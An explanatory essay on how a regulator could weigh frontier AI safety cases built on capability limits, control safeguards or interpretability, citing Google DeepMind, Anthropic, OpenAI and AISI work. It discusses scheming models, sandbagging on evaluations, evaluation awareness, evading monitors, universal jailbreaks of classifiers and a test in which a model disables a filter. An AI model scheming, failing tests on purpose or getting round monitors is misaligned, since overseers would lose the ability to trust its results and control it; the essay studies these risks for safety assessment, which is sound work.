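# How a regulator could judge two very different frontier safety cases as equally adequate

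## Safety cases and the decision a regulator has to make

A safety case is a structured argument, built on evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies that want to run a nuclear plant, a railway or an offshore oil installation write one to get a licence, and the regulator decides whether the argument is sound. Since 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have been working out what a safety case would look like for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day.

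Applicants can usually choose how to argue for safety, and with frontier AI this makes the regulator's decision harder. Suppose two developers ask permission to release models that look about equally capable. One submits test results meant to show that its model cannot give serious help to someone planning a cyberattack. The other describes its monitoring software, its checks on who may open an account, and a team of hired attackers who spent weeks trying to get past both and failed. It makes no claim about what its model cannot do. The two applications have almost no evidence in common. The regulator must decide on both, and to approve both it needs a standard of adequacy that both arguments meet.

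### What a safety case contains

A safety case is usually defined as a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, takes this definition from Standard 00-56, which the Ministry of Defence uses in procurement. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) splits the definition into four components. The scope fixes the system, the setting and the conditions under which the case holds. The objectives state what "safe enough" means. The arguments explain why the evidence gives sufficient reason to think that the system meets the objectives. The evidence includes test results, expert judgements and mathematical models. When the developer writes an objective as a single statement about safety that the whole case is meant to establish, that statement is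 called the top-level claim.

A safety case has to explain why the test results justify the conclusion that the system is safe, so a developer can run every recommended test and still not have one. The reviewer starts by assuming the system is unsafe. Buhl and colleagues trace this demand to a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Regulators in energy, petrochemicals and transport had relied on design rules for products, and critics objected that a company could follow the rules without assessing the safety of its system as a whole.

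Engineers use several notations to lay out a safety case. In claims-arguments-evidence notation, a claim is a statement that may be true or false, evidence is what the developer offers to support it, and an argument explains why the evidence or a set of smaller claims supports the claim. Other notations use "argument" for the whole chain of reasoning, so "argument step" is a clearer term for a single inference.

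Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for an imaginary model with a trillion parameters, open to anyone with a free online account. In claims-arguments-evidence form, a reduced version begins with this top-level claim: in that setting, the probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year. The argument step under it is that a model would need certain dangerous capabilities to cause such an event, that experts have drawn a red line for each of them, and that a model which crosses none of the lines is therefore safe enough. The sub-claims then look like this, with cyberattack standing in for the whole list of dangers:

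| Sub-claim | Evidence | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| The red lines are in the right places | Record of the consultation in which experts chose them | The experts may have missed a route to the same harm that needs less skill |
| The model does not cross the red line for cyberattack | The developer's test report, and a report by outside red-teamers (people hired to find the worst that the system can do) | The testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do |
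| A year of better prompting and software tools, plus some further training, will not carry it across | A forecast extrapolated from past improvements | A new technique may bring a bigger jump than the trend |

The entries on the right are defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument. Buhl and colleagues do not list these particular defeaters, but they point out that evidence rarely proves a claim and that defeaters can override the reasons it provides. A defeater can also undermine the argument step without casting doubt on any sub-claim. For example, a model might cross no red line but still kill people by malfunctioning in a high-risk setting where operators had come to depend on it. Buhl and colleagues concede that arguments about dangerous capabilities do not cover such failures.

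The example's top-level claim is a probability of one in ten million, but the evidence consists of test reports, expert opinion and a forecast. None of these measures a probability that small, so somebody has to judge that together they are enough. More testing would not obviously close this gap. Buhl and colleagues say they do not offer the sketch as sufficient or sound, even for near-term systems. They expect early cases to rest on vaguer objectives, such as "no unacceptable risk", or on stand-ins such as a capability threshold.

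### Who writes the case, who reviews it and who decides

In March 2024, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues described in *Safety Cases* how developers might justify the safety of advanced AI. Buhl and colleagues drew on that work and added a detailed account of how safety cases are used to make decisions. The developer writes the case, and a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it. The case then goes to whoever has the power to decide, such as the company's board or a regulator. In some settings the regulator both reviews and decides.

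The reviewer has to check whether the sub-claims, if true, imply the top-level claim, and whether the evidence adequately supports each sub-claim. Buhl and colleagues also propose that reviewers verify selected evidence themselves, for example by rerunning some of the capability tests. That takes expertise, time and access to the model, and a public body may find it hard to hire people who could earn far more at the companies under review.

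Buhl and colleagues expect that, under regulation, the regulator will usually set the objectives and the developer will choose the argument. Regulators may publish guidance on the kinds of argument they accept or prefer, but the developer still chooses. Very different safety cases are therefore a normal result of this system, and the flexibility that allows them is one of the main reasons for using safety cases. To write detailed rules instead, a regulator would have to know which safety practices work, and nobody knows this with much confidence for frontier AI. Detailed rules also go out of date and give developers little reason to invent better practices.

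However, safety cases are harder to judge consistently. An official can check compliance with a specific rule in much the same way for every company, whereas a bespoke case calls for judgement. Buhl and colleagues warn that, as a result, weak cases may sometimes pass, reviewers have more room to do favours, and outsiders find it hard to follow decisions about long technical documents that are partly secret. With the two developers above, one reviewer may be generous about test results and strict about safeguards while another does the reverse, and neither would be breaking any rule. Buhl and colleagues still favour safety cases for frontier AI, because the field changes fast and the few developers hold most of the expertise and are mostly well funded. They would add fixed rules in areas of risk that people understand better.

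Experience in other industries gives some reason for caution about safety cases. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on whether they work, although most practitioners believe they do. Critics say the documents can create false assurance. The best-known criticism came after a Royal Air Force Nimrod was lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave reviewed the loss and proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", so that evaluators would concentrate on how a system might fail. Clymer and colleagues want regulators to read both a safety case and a risk case. A team of outside experts would write the risk case, and the regulator would decide after hearing the two sides, roughly as in a trial.

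### Four families of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a developer might use by the reason each one gives for expecting no catastrophe.

- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with all restrictions removed.
- Control: the system could not cause a catastrophe given the measures that surround it, such as monitoring or isolation.
- Trustworthiness: the system could cause a catastrophe, but it will not, because it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
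- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers have judged the system to be safe.

They illustrate the scheme with a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant, because he is in jail, because he does not steal, or because the head of the security service says it is.

A capability-limitation case depends mainly on inability, and a control-based case depends mainly on control. Clymer and colleagues expect a full safety case to combine arguments from several families, and even a single rule can rest on more than one. They discuss a policy of the developer Anthropic, which in 2023 committed to securing a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) if the model proved able to survive and copy itself on the internet. As they reconstruct the reasoning, a system is probably safe if it cannot replicate on its own, or if its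 weights are secure and the developer monitors its actions on the server well enough. Either condition is treated as sufficient, but the reasoning doesn't show that the two leave the same amount of risk. A regulator who accepts both is therefore treating them as equivalent, perhaps without noticing.

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, is a way of getting evidence, and it can support more than one kind of claim. It is not a fifth family, because the four families differ in what the developer claims about the system. Clymer and colleagues list it among their examples of trustworthiness arguments, which is its most natural use. A developer looks inside the model for signs of harmful aims and offers the result as a reason to trust it. They also list it once under control, as a means of constraining a model's reasoning. AISI distinguishes between using interpretability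 only to detect misalignment (aims or behaviour that depart from what the developer intended) and using it to remove the misalignment. Because an "interpretability-based case" is named after its main evidence and a capability-limitation case after its main claim, a reviewer who gets one of each has to find out what the interpretability evidence is meant to establish before comparing them.

Buhl and colleagues explain that developers might turn to such evidence because a capable model may recognise a test and change its behaviour to pass, so good behaviour under testing is weaker evidence than it seems. Examining the model's internals might avoid this problem. But writing in 2024, they judged that even the developers did not understand their models well enough to do this.

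### Why developers will send in unlike cases

The most important reason safety cases differ is that models differ in capability. A developer can use an inability argument only while its model is unable to do the harm. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on inability, then on control, then on trustworthiness, and eventually on deference, as models grow more powerful. They give arguments from capability tests top marks for the strength they can reach, but low marks for how well they extend to more capable models, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some dangerous capabilities too. Two developers whose models fall on either side of a capability threshold will therefore argue differently even if they agree about everything else.

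How a developer releases its model also limits which safety arguments it can use. A control argument requires the developer to keep the weights private, since anyone with a copy can run the model without the monitor. A company that offers the model only through its own servers can argue either control or inability, but one that publishes the weights has to use another argument, most obviously inability.

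The state of the science also leads developers to build different safety cases. Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen example arguments on practicality (how soon a developer could use them), the most confidence they could give, and how well they would carry over to much more powerful systems. None got full marks on all three. When every option has a known weakness, competent teams will choose different ones, partly according to the research they already do well. AISI cites the variety among developers as a reason to let them tailor their cases. It also reports that researchers disagree strongly about how well particular safety methods work and whether capable models will try to subvert them, so reviewers cannot simply look up which choice was better.

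If the two models are alike, each developer's file can provide evidence about the other's model. Suppose the developer that relies on safeguards records that its model planned a working attack when they were switched off. The regulator then has reason to re-examine the tests that led the other developer to report that a very similar model could not. The discrepancy may have an innocent explanation, such as a difference in training data, but only the regulator is likely to have seen both files, so neither developer can be expected to point it out.

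### How far safety cases have come into use

Most developers began with a safety framework, which is less demanding than a safety case. A framework is a company's general policy for measuring and reducing the risks of its models, while a safety case concerns one system in one setting. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues counted more than eleven published frameworks and presented safety cases as a way to carry out the plans in them. According to AISI, two companies had written the idea of a safety case into their policies by 2024. Anthropic's sketch of its rules for more capable models included "affirmative cases", and Google DeepMind's included a safety case that a red team would have to validate.

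The European Union already obliges frontier developers to manage the risks of their models, but a regulator asked to compare two safety cases today would have few complete examples to learn from. AISI's programme set out to produce sketches, which spell out the argument and evidence that a particular safety method would need, often with guesses in place of results that nobody has yet. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) still worked from theoretical sketches in its case study on deceptive alignment and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and it criticised AI researchers for neglecting methods that older safety-critical industries had developed. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but described full safety cases as "an aspirational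 north star".

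## Arguing that the model lacks the capability to cause harm

A capability-limitation case is an argument that the model could not do the harm even without safeguards. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) called this the simplest and best understood kind of argument and noted that developers already relied on it for most of their models, sometimes implicitly. Their template makes the argument explicit for one danger, cyberattacks, and leaves developers to fill in their own results.

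### From a named harm to a failed test

The developer begins by defining the harm precisely enough to test for it. Goemans and colleagues divide cyber risk into risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, a technical non-expert uses the AI system to find and exploit software vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The danger is that the system raises this person's ability to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer should examine at least the attacks that demand the least skill, because a model that is no help with those is unlikely to be much help with harder ones.

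The developer then works out which capabilities the harm requires. In the example, these are finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The developer can't test them on a real power grid, so it chooses proxy tasks that it can run safely and on which success tends to go with success at the real task. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag challenges, where the model must find a string of characters that testers have hidden in a target system. A program can score these by checking whether the model found the string.

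To interpret a model's score, the developer needs to estimate what a non-expert and an apprentice would each score on the same tasks using only internet search, and set its threshold accordingly. The best way to estimate this is to run an experiment, although volunteers may not try as hard as real criminals.

Once the tasks and the threshold are set, the developer tries to get the best performance it can out of the model. Researchers call this elicitation. The developer rewrites the prompts, gives the model tools such as a web browser, adds scaffolding (software that lets a model work through a long task in steps) and trains the model further on examples of the task. Under the most demanding standard, the developer stops only when more effort brings little improvement.

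If the model still falls short of the threshold, the developer infers that it could not give the non-expert this help in real use. Goemans and colleagues call this kind of step a substitution, because the developer replaces a claim about the world with a claim about a test. To justify the substitution, the developer needs to show that the tasks and testing conditions are representative of real use.

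Tests like these cover only the attacks that somebody has thought of. For new kinds of attack, Goemans and colleagues rely on evidence that the developer watches for them after release, revises the safety case when one turns up, and has a procedure for taking the model offline quickly. They name two defeaters: the harm may come faster than anyone can respond, and a company has strong reasons not to withdraw its own product. Part of this argument about what a model cannot do therefore depends on monitoring, and a regulator who compares it with a control-based case may find that both developers rely on the same kind of safeguard.

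### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the same approach to scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the company's most capable model at the time, could not cause severe harm in this way while the company used it internally. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), who reviewed the case from outside in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, lay out its two premises:

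1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them.

Stealth here means the model's ability to get around basic oversight. Situational awareness means its ability to work out the relevant details of its deployment and use them.

The first premise comes from considering how a scheming model inside an AI company might do damage by sabotaging the company's code, research or decisions. Phuong and colleagues reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled human employees from sabotaging or taking over their companies, so a model under comparable oversight would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans. This is again an assumption about safeguards inside an argument about capability. The team conceded that it could fail if a model acts faster than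 its overseers, if it has more opportunities than any employee, or if reviewers face too much AI-written code to check it as carefully as they would check a colleague's.

Let *q* be the chance that the first premise is wrong, and let *s* and *a* be the chances, given the test results, that the model has enough stealth and enough awareness. The chance that the model could cause the harm is then at most *q* plus the smaller of *s* and *a*. Google DeepMind did not put numbers on these doubts, but a reviewer can use the formula to see which evidence matters most. With made-up values of 5% for *q*, 40% for *s* and 10% for *a*, the limit is 15%. Better evidence on awareness or for the first premise would lower that limit, but slightly better evidence on stealth would not.

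Google DeepMind tested the two abilities with five stealth challenges and eleven situational-awareness challenges. In a stealth challenge, the model has to reach a devious objective without raising suspicion. In one, it works in customer support and must resolve as many tickets as possible while following the company's rules. It can resolve more by cheating, as long as an overseer does not catch it, and the testers compare its score with those of people who did the same job. The awareness challenges test whether the model can reason about itself as an agent running in a particular software environment, and change that environment to complete a task. For example, it may have to switch off a filter that blocks swear words before it can write an angry email.

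*Gemini 2.5* (2025), the company's technical report on the model, describes the results. The testers gave the model 50 attempts at each challenge. It never succeeded on eight of the eleven awareness challenges, and its best success rate on the other three was 42%, on a task that required giving itself access to more tools by changing the configuration. It did better at stealth. It rarely succeeded on three of the five stealth challenges, but its success rate was about 44% on Decision Sabotage and about 35% on Oversight Pattern, which is similar to human performance. The company counts two of the five stealth challenges and two of the eleven awareness challenges as solved.

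The argument therefore depended mostly on the awareness results. These were strong, but fifty failures in a row do not prove that the success rate is zero. If the attempts are independent, a model with a true success rate of just under 6% would still fail all fifty about one time in twenty. A success rate that high matters for a model that a company's staff run thousands of times a day, although a clumsy attempt at sabotage might also expose the model.

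### Why regulators may like such cases

Other people can repeat the tests. Google DeepMind released its evaluations openly and reused them on its next major model. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), that model solved three of the eleven awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. A regulator could give two competing developers' models the same tasks, but it would be much harder to test two different sets of safeguards this way. It could also hire experienced testers, since capability tests were already central to major developers' safety work when Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024.

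A second attraction is that a true claim of inability still holds if the safeguards fail. A model that cannot plan a serious cyberattack still cannot plan one after somebody steals its weights or bypasses its refusals. If the claim stops being true, there is a fair chance that somebody will notice, because the model will start to pass a known test that it used to fail.

The Gemini 3 Pro report describes five stealth tests but gives the result out of four, so the two models' stealth scores are not directly comparable. Google DeepMind also said that it had not tied these tests to explicit criteria for accepting risk, because the research was too young. Readers of the report cannot tell what score would have delayed a release. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* now includes a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's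 Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the definition vague and says it is unclear which tests would determine whether a model has reached the level.

### What has to be true for a failed test to count

The argument that a model could not do the harm because it failed the tests rests on three assumptions. The proxy tasks must be valid, the testers must have drawn out everything the model can do, and the model must not have failed on purpose. If any of these assumptions is false, the top-level claim is unsupported.

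A proxy task for an inability argument should be easier than the harmful task it stands in for, because a model that fails the easier task will very probably fail the harder one too. If the proxy is harder, a dangerous model can fail it. Google DeepMind's team admitted that its stealth challenges might be too hard or too specific, and might not generalise to sabotage of code or research. The team also had very few human scores for comparison, and those were noisy. Barrett and colleagues judged that the results gave only weak support to claims about the model in actual use. Commercial pressure can make this problem worse, since a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to choose tasks that the model does badly. Goemans and colleagues suggest that outsiders validate the choice of tasks.

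A developer can sometimes check the proxies against performance on real tasks. For biological weapons, written questions and expert red-teaming cannot measure the hands-on skill that laboratory work demands. Google DeepMind therefore looked at early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices did physical laboratory work, some with help from language models and others with only the internet. The models in the trial included Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Gemini 3 Pro, the model under assessment. Such trials are slow, and the developer may have moved on to a new model by the time results are available.

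The assumption about elicitation is awkward because a model's failure on a test sets only a lower limit on its ability. Someone with better prompts, scaffolding or training data may later succeed with the same model. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a state that could use its own collection of software vulnerabilities to train the model in ways the developer cannot reproduce. They propose setting the threshold well below the dangerous level. Google DeepMind similarly uses alert thresholds, which should go off before a model reaches the critical level, and early enough to cover the time until the next assessment. Developers do not always trust their own elicitation. In its pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) claimed that its model had weak deception capabilities on complex tasks but added, "We lack high confidence in our elicitation of these capabilities."

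Better prompts will not help if the model is sandbagging, or failing deliberately. Goemans and colleagues considered this very unlikely for the models of 2024, but they included a defence in which the tester trains the model on demonstrations of the task done well. This should make it hard for a model that has been hiding an ability to keep its score down. They acknowledged that the defence may not work if the demonstrations are poor or if the training does not carry over to new tasks. They also suggested watching how scores rise from one model in a family to the next, since a scheming model would need a sudden jump in ability to get past such training unnoticed.

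Deliberate failure is a fairly remote problem if the worry is that criminals will misuse the model, but it is central to the case if the worry is scheming. To fail a test on purpose without anyone noticing, a model has to recognise the test and conceal what it is doing. Those are forms of the abilities that Google DeepMind's tests were designed to detect, so the tests are least reliable for the kind of model they are supposed to rule out.

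In 2025, a developer could still cite poor situational awareness as a reason not to worry much about this, but that has become harder. In testing described by the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's investigators, who looked at the model's internals, connected its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) quotes these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and complains that the company gave little or no indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

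Both results come from behavioural tests, and neither shows the model hiding a capability. A model can know it is being tested and still do its best. But a developer can no longer defend a low score by saying the model did not know it was a test, so the developer needs direct evidence that the model was trying. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on "Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

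### How a capability-limitation case expires

A case can satisfy all three assumptions and still hold only briefly, because the developer is working to make its next model more capable. Situational awareness, for instance, makes a model a better agent. Phuong and colleagues extended their conclusion only to the model's immediate successors, and only for four months.

Evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability can quickly go out of date, as tests of cyberattack skills show. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built a series of harder test networks in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December,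 AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run without human help. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the last one, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

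If OpenAI had used Zero Energy to argue that GPT-5.6 Sol could not break into a hardened network, a record of only failures would have looked like strong evidence, but a regulator could have learned almost nothing from it about later models. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol below its "Critical" level for cyber capability, which covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote of the then-unreleased Astra that "we cannot rule out" the Critical level. Once a developer says this, it can no longer base its safety case on the model lacking that capability.

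Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the limits of the Zero Energy result. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The missing safeguards don't weaken the result as evidence against a claim of inability, because such a claim doesn't rely on safeguards. Given the other two limits, a developer could still argue that its model would fail without a head start against a network with alert defenders, but it would have to run that test and show the failures.

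When a model beats a test, developers often move to a harder one. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set of cybersecurity tests and none of 13 in a newer set. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, and kept its safeguards in place. That may well have been right, but failure on a harder test supports a narrower claim than failure on the original would have, and a regulator should check that the top-level claim has narrowed to match. Google DeepMind also notes in *Gemini 2.5* that each new benchmark can cost more and take longer to build than the one before.

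A case can expire even without a new model, if somebody finds a better way to use the existing one. The developer therefore has to set a review date and also list the events that would reopen the case sooner, such as a new scaffolding method or an unexpected jump in scores. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can then add safeguards or withdraw the model, but one that has published the weights can't do either. This is why Goemans and colleagues want the safety case for an open model to cover developments further into the future from the start.

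## Arguing from safeguards around the model or from its internals

A developer that concedes that its model has a dangerous capability has to base its safety case on either the safeguards around the model or evidence from the model's internals that it has no harmful aims.

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, break the chance of harm from scheming into three parts:

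chance of harm = (chance that the model can scheme) × (chance that it will, if it can) × (chance of harm, if it does)

A control-based case tries to show that harm is unlikely even if the model schemes. To be cautious, the developer can set the other two chances in the formula at 100%. An interpretability-based case tries to show that a model able to scheme is unlikely to do so. Balesni and colleagues think any numbers put into the formula today would very likely be badly calibrated, but the formula still explains why the two developers' files would have so little in common.

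The formula covers only scheming. If the danger is that a criminal will misuse the model, the threat comes from the criminal's aims, so finding no problem with the model's own aims gives a regulator little reassurance. A control-based case can cover both scheming and misuse.

### What a control-based case claims

The top-level claim of a control-based case covers a whole deployment, including the model, the monitoring software, the people who review what the software flags, and the rules on who may use the system. The same model could therefore have a sound case for use by fifty of the company's engineers but not for use by the public. Clymer and colleagues also tie the claim to a deployment window, a fixed period after which regulators must reassess the system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates claims that hold only under particular constraints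 from claims that assert safety directly.

To build the argument, the developer decides which parts of the system to trust and assumes that the rest will act as harmfully as they can. Clymer and colleagues give the example of one model that monitors another. The developer assumes that the monitor is reliable, and that the monitored model and its users are pursuing their best strategy for causing a catastrophe. The developer then needs a trustworthiness argument to justify relying on the monitor. A control-based case can therefore contain a claim about how a second model will behave, which a reviewer could miss by reading only the test results for the safeguards.

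### Testing safeguards under pressure

The main evidence for a control-based case comes from people trying hard to defeat the safeguards. Balesni and colleagues propose a contest in which a blue team describes the safeguards and explains why they would hold even if the model tried to subvert them. A red team names something unsafe it thinks the model could still do and proposes a test. A judge decides whether the failure would be serious enough to invalidate the safety case and whether the test is good and fair. The red team then runs the test. If the safeguards fail, the blue team must change them, and a new round begins.

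The developer may release the model once the red team has no more proposals that the judge will accept. The red team can keep making proposals after release, and the judge can pause or restrict the deployment. As of 2024, nobody had tested this process extensively in practice.

A regulator should ask for the record of every round of testing as well as the final result. Safeguards that needed nine repairs may pass the last test just as safeguards that held from the start do, but the repairs are a reason to suspect another weakness.

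Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (May 2025) argues from safeguards that the company's measures meet its own standard for models with certain capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Classifiers check the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of harmful information. Security measures protect the model's weights from theft by non-state actors. Anthropic wrote that its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect". A regulator would still have to decide whether Anthropic's standard is strict enough.

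Long testing also provides only limited assurance. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, experts spent more than 3,000 hours red-teaming a prototype of the company's classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many harmful requests. If every hour had the same independent chance of success, that record would rule out, with 95% confidence, a success rate above about one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, attackers who together spent 100,000 hours could still succeed about 100 times. Clymer and colleagues note more generally that users may collectively put in far more effort than the evaluators did.

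### What a control-based case assumes

The red team's failure counts as evidence only if the red team is better than the model at defeating the safeguards. Balesni and colleagues give some reasons to believe it is. The red team can learn from its failures, whereas a model that fails will probably be detected. The red team also knows the company's security arrangements and can get help from search engines and from weaker AI models that the company trusts. But Balesni and colleagues know of no reliable way to show that the red team is better.

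*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) predicts that the argument will become much harder to maintain once models exceed human ability, especially in software engineering and cybersecurity. This is already a practical concern because GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest test network without human help.

The red team must also want to find problems. If its members own shares in the company, a delayed release may cost them money. Balesni and colleagues suggest paying the team more for finding bigger flaws, or including outsiders such as government institutes.

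Safeguards can deteriorate, too. Human reviewers become less vigilant after a long period without incidents, and a company may start using the model for work that the red team never considered. Regular simulated attacks help keep reviewers alert and reveal any decline.

All of this depends on keeping the weights secure. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* criticizes OpenAI for giving no substantive account of its security and not saying which kinds of attacker it could keep out. Google DeepMind claimed to have reached a particular security level but did not justify this. The article accepts the claim but considers the level too low to prevent misuse. A regulator therefore has to examine how the company runs its security and staffing, as well as how the model performs.

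### What researchers inspect inside a model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a large set of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out from the activations what the model is representing.

One tool is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into features. Each feature tends to become active when a certain concept is present. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on Anthropic's methods, describes the one Anthropic used on its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic trained it on a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its features include "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic then calculated which features had influenced the model's behaviour.

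A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier that researchers train to tell apart the activations from examples they have already sorted, such as true and false statements by a model. They can then run it on new activations.

Researchers can also alter the activations to see whether the model behaves differently. They might steer the model by adding a pattern they associate with honesty, or they might switch a feature off. If the behaviour changes, the pattern or feature plays some part in causing it. A probe alone cannot show this, because it may detect something that merely accompanies the behaviour.

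### From a finding to a claim about the model's aims

These methods detect patterns, and a pattern is not an aim. To get from one to the other, the developer has to defend an argument roughly like this:

1. The detector responds when the model plans to deceive or do harm.
2. The model could not carry out such a plan without setting off the detector.
3. The detector stayed quiet in situations that represent real use.
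4. The model therefore has no such plan.

The detector may respond to deception as a topic. A model that summarises a crime novel has to represent lying and concealment, but it isn't planning to do either. If the developer makes the detector less sensitive to avoid these false alarms, it may miss real plans.

The claim that no plan could escape the detector is harder to defend. A developer might deliberately train a model to misbehave, switch off one of its features and find that the misbehaviour stops. This is good evidence that the feature contributes to misbehaviour in that model, but it doesn't show that every harmful plan needs the feature, since another combination of features might produce the same behaviour.

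A developer may take on these difficulties because good behaviour in tests has several possible explanations. Balesni and colleagues discuss honeypots, which are staged situations that give a model with harmful aims a strong reason to reveal them. A model may pass because it has no such aims, because it thinks the situation is fake, or because it judges the risk of getting caught too high. It may also pass by chance if it rarely misbehaves. A model that misbehaves at one opportunity in 10,000 would pass 1,000 honeypots in a row about nine times in ten. A detector that recognised an intention to appear aligned could help the developer start to distinguish these explanations.

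In 2024, Balesni and colleagues thought that arguments about a model's aims could support a safety case but not be its main basis, because researchers did not agree on how to make such arguments strong.

### When finding nothing counts as evidence

How much a clean inspection should reassure a regulator depends on how often the method finds problems that are there. Let *p* be the chance, before the inspection, that the model has a harmful aim. Let *d* be the chance that the method detects such an aim, and *f* the chance that it raises a false alarm about a harmless model. After a clean result, the chance that the model has a harmful aim is

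*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose that *p* is 10% and the method never raises false alarms. A clean result then lowers the chance of harmful aims to about 0.1% if the method detects 99% of such aims, but only to about 4% if it detects 60%, and to about 8% if it detects 20%. A regulator who doesn't know the detection rate can't tell which of these figures applies.

The most direct way to estimate the rate is to plant faults. One team trains models to have a hidden fault, and another team searches for it without knowing what it is. Researchers call these models "model organisms", after the animals biologists use to study disease. A good result shows that the method finds planted faults, but the developer still has to argue that it would find a fault that arose by accident in ordinary training.

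*Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises frontier AI safety cases that call a system safe because the developer cannot find anything wrong with it at release. Aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and testing is one part of the argument for their safety. By the same reasoning, an interpretability-based case would be stronger if the developer could also explain why the model's training was unlikely to produce harmful aims.

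### Anthropic's three sketches

*Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (Grosse, 2024) is an early text that presents different safety arguments about the same threat, sabotage, in which a model deliberately undermines safety tests, monitoring or the organisation that uses it. The sketches concern models at AI Safety Level 4, a category in Anthropic's safety policy for models that might cause catastrophic harm through misuse or by acting on their own. The sketches are hypothetical, and Anthropic did not adopt them as policy.

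In the interpretability sketch, the developer finds features associated with deception, malign planning and harmful intent, and monitors them while the model works. The central claim is that the model could not commit sabotage without triggering this monitoring. The developer also steers features to learn whether the model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested. To check the method as a whole, a red team tries to build a misaligned model that passes the tests but can still act harmfully in some specific context.

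The argument assumes that the model cannot manipulate its own activations to avoid detection. Grosse considered such manipulation well beyond the model's plausible abilities, but added that a real safety case would have to justify the assumption and that it was not clear how. Grosse also acknowledged that reliable warning features are hard to identify and that deliberately misaligned models may not resemble models that become misaligned by accident.

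The control sketch assumes that the model may be malign and deceptive. The developer restricts where the model can be used and tries to show that any attempt at serious harm would probably be detected in testing or in use. The restrictions make the model less useful, and the tests need realistic simulations, which are expensive. Grosse called it an open problem to determine whether a model can distinguish these simulations from real use.

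In the incentives sketch, the developer studies whether training rewards deception. It gives the model a scratchpad for its reasoning and hides the scratchpad from the system that assigns rewards. Researchers then compare the average reward for deceptive and honest samples and check whether deception becomes more common during training. If deception earns no extra reward, training is unlikely to have made it a dominant strategy. However, the model may do some of its reasoning outside the scratchpad, or may have been deceptive before this stage of training began.

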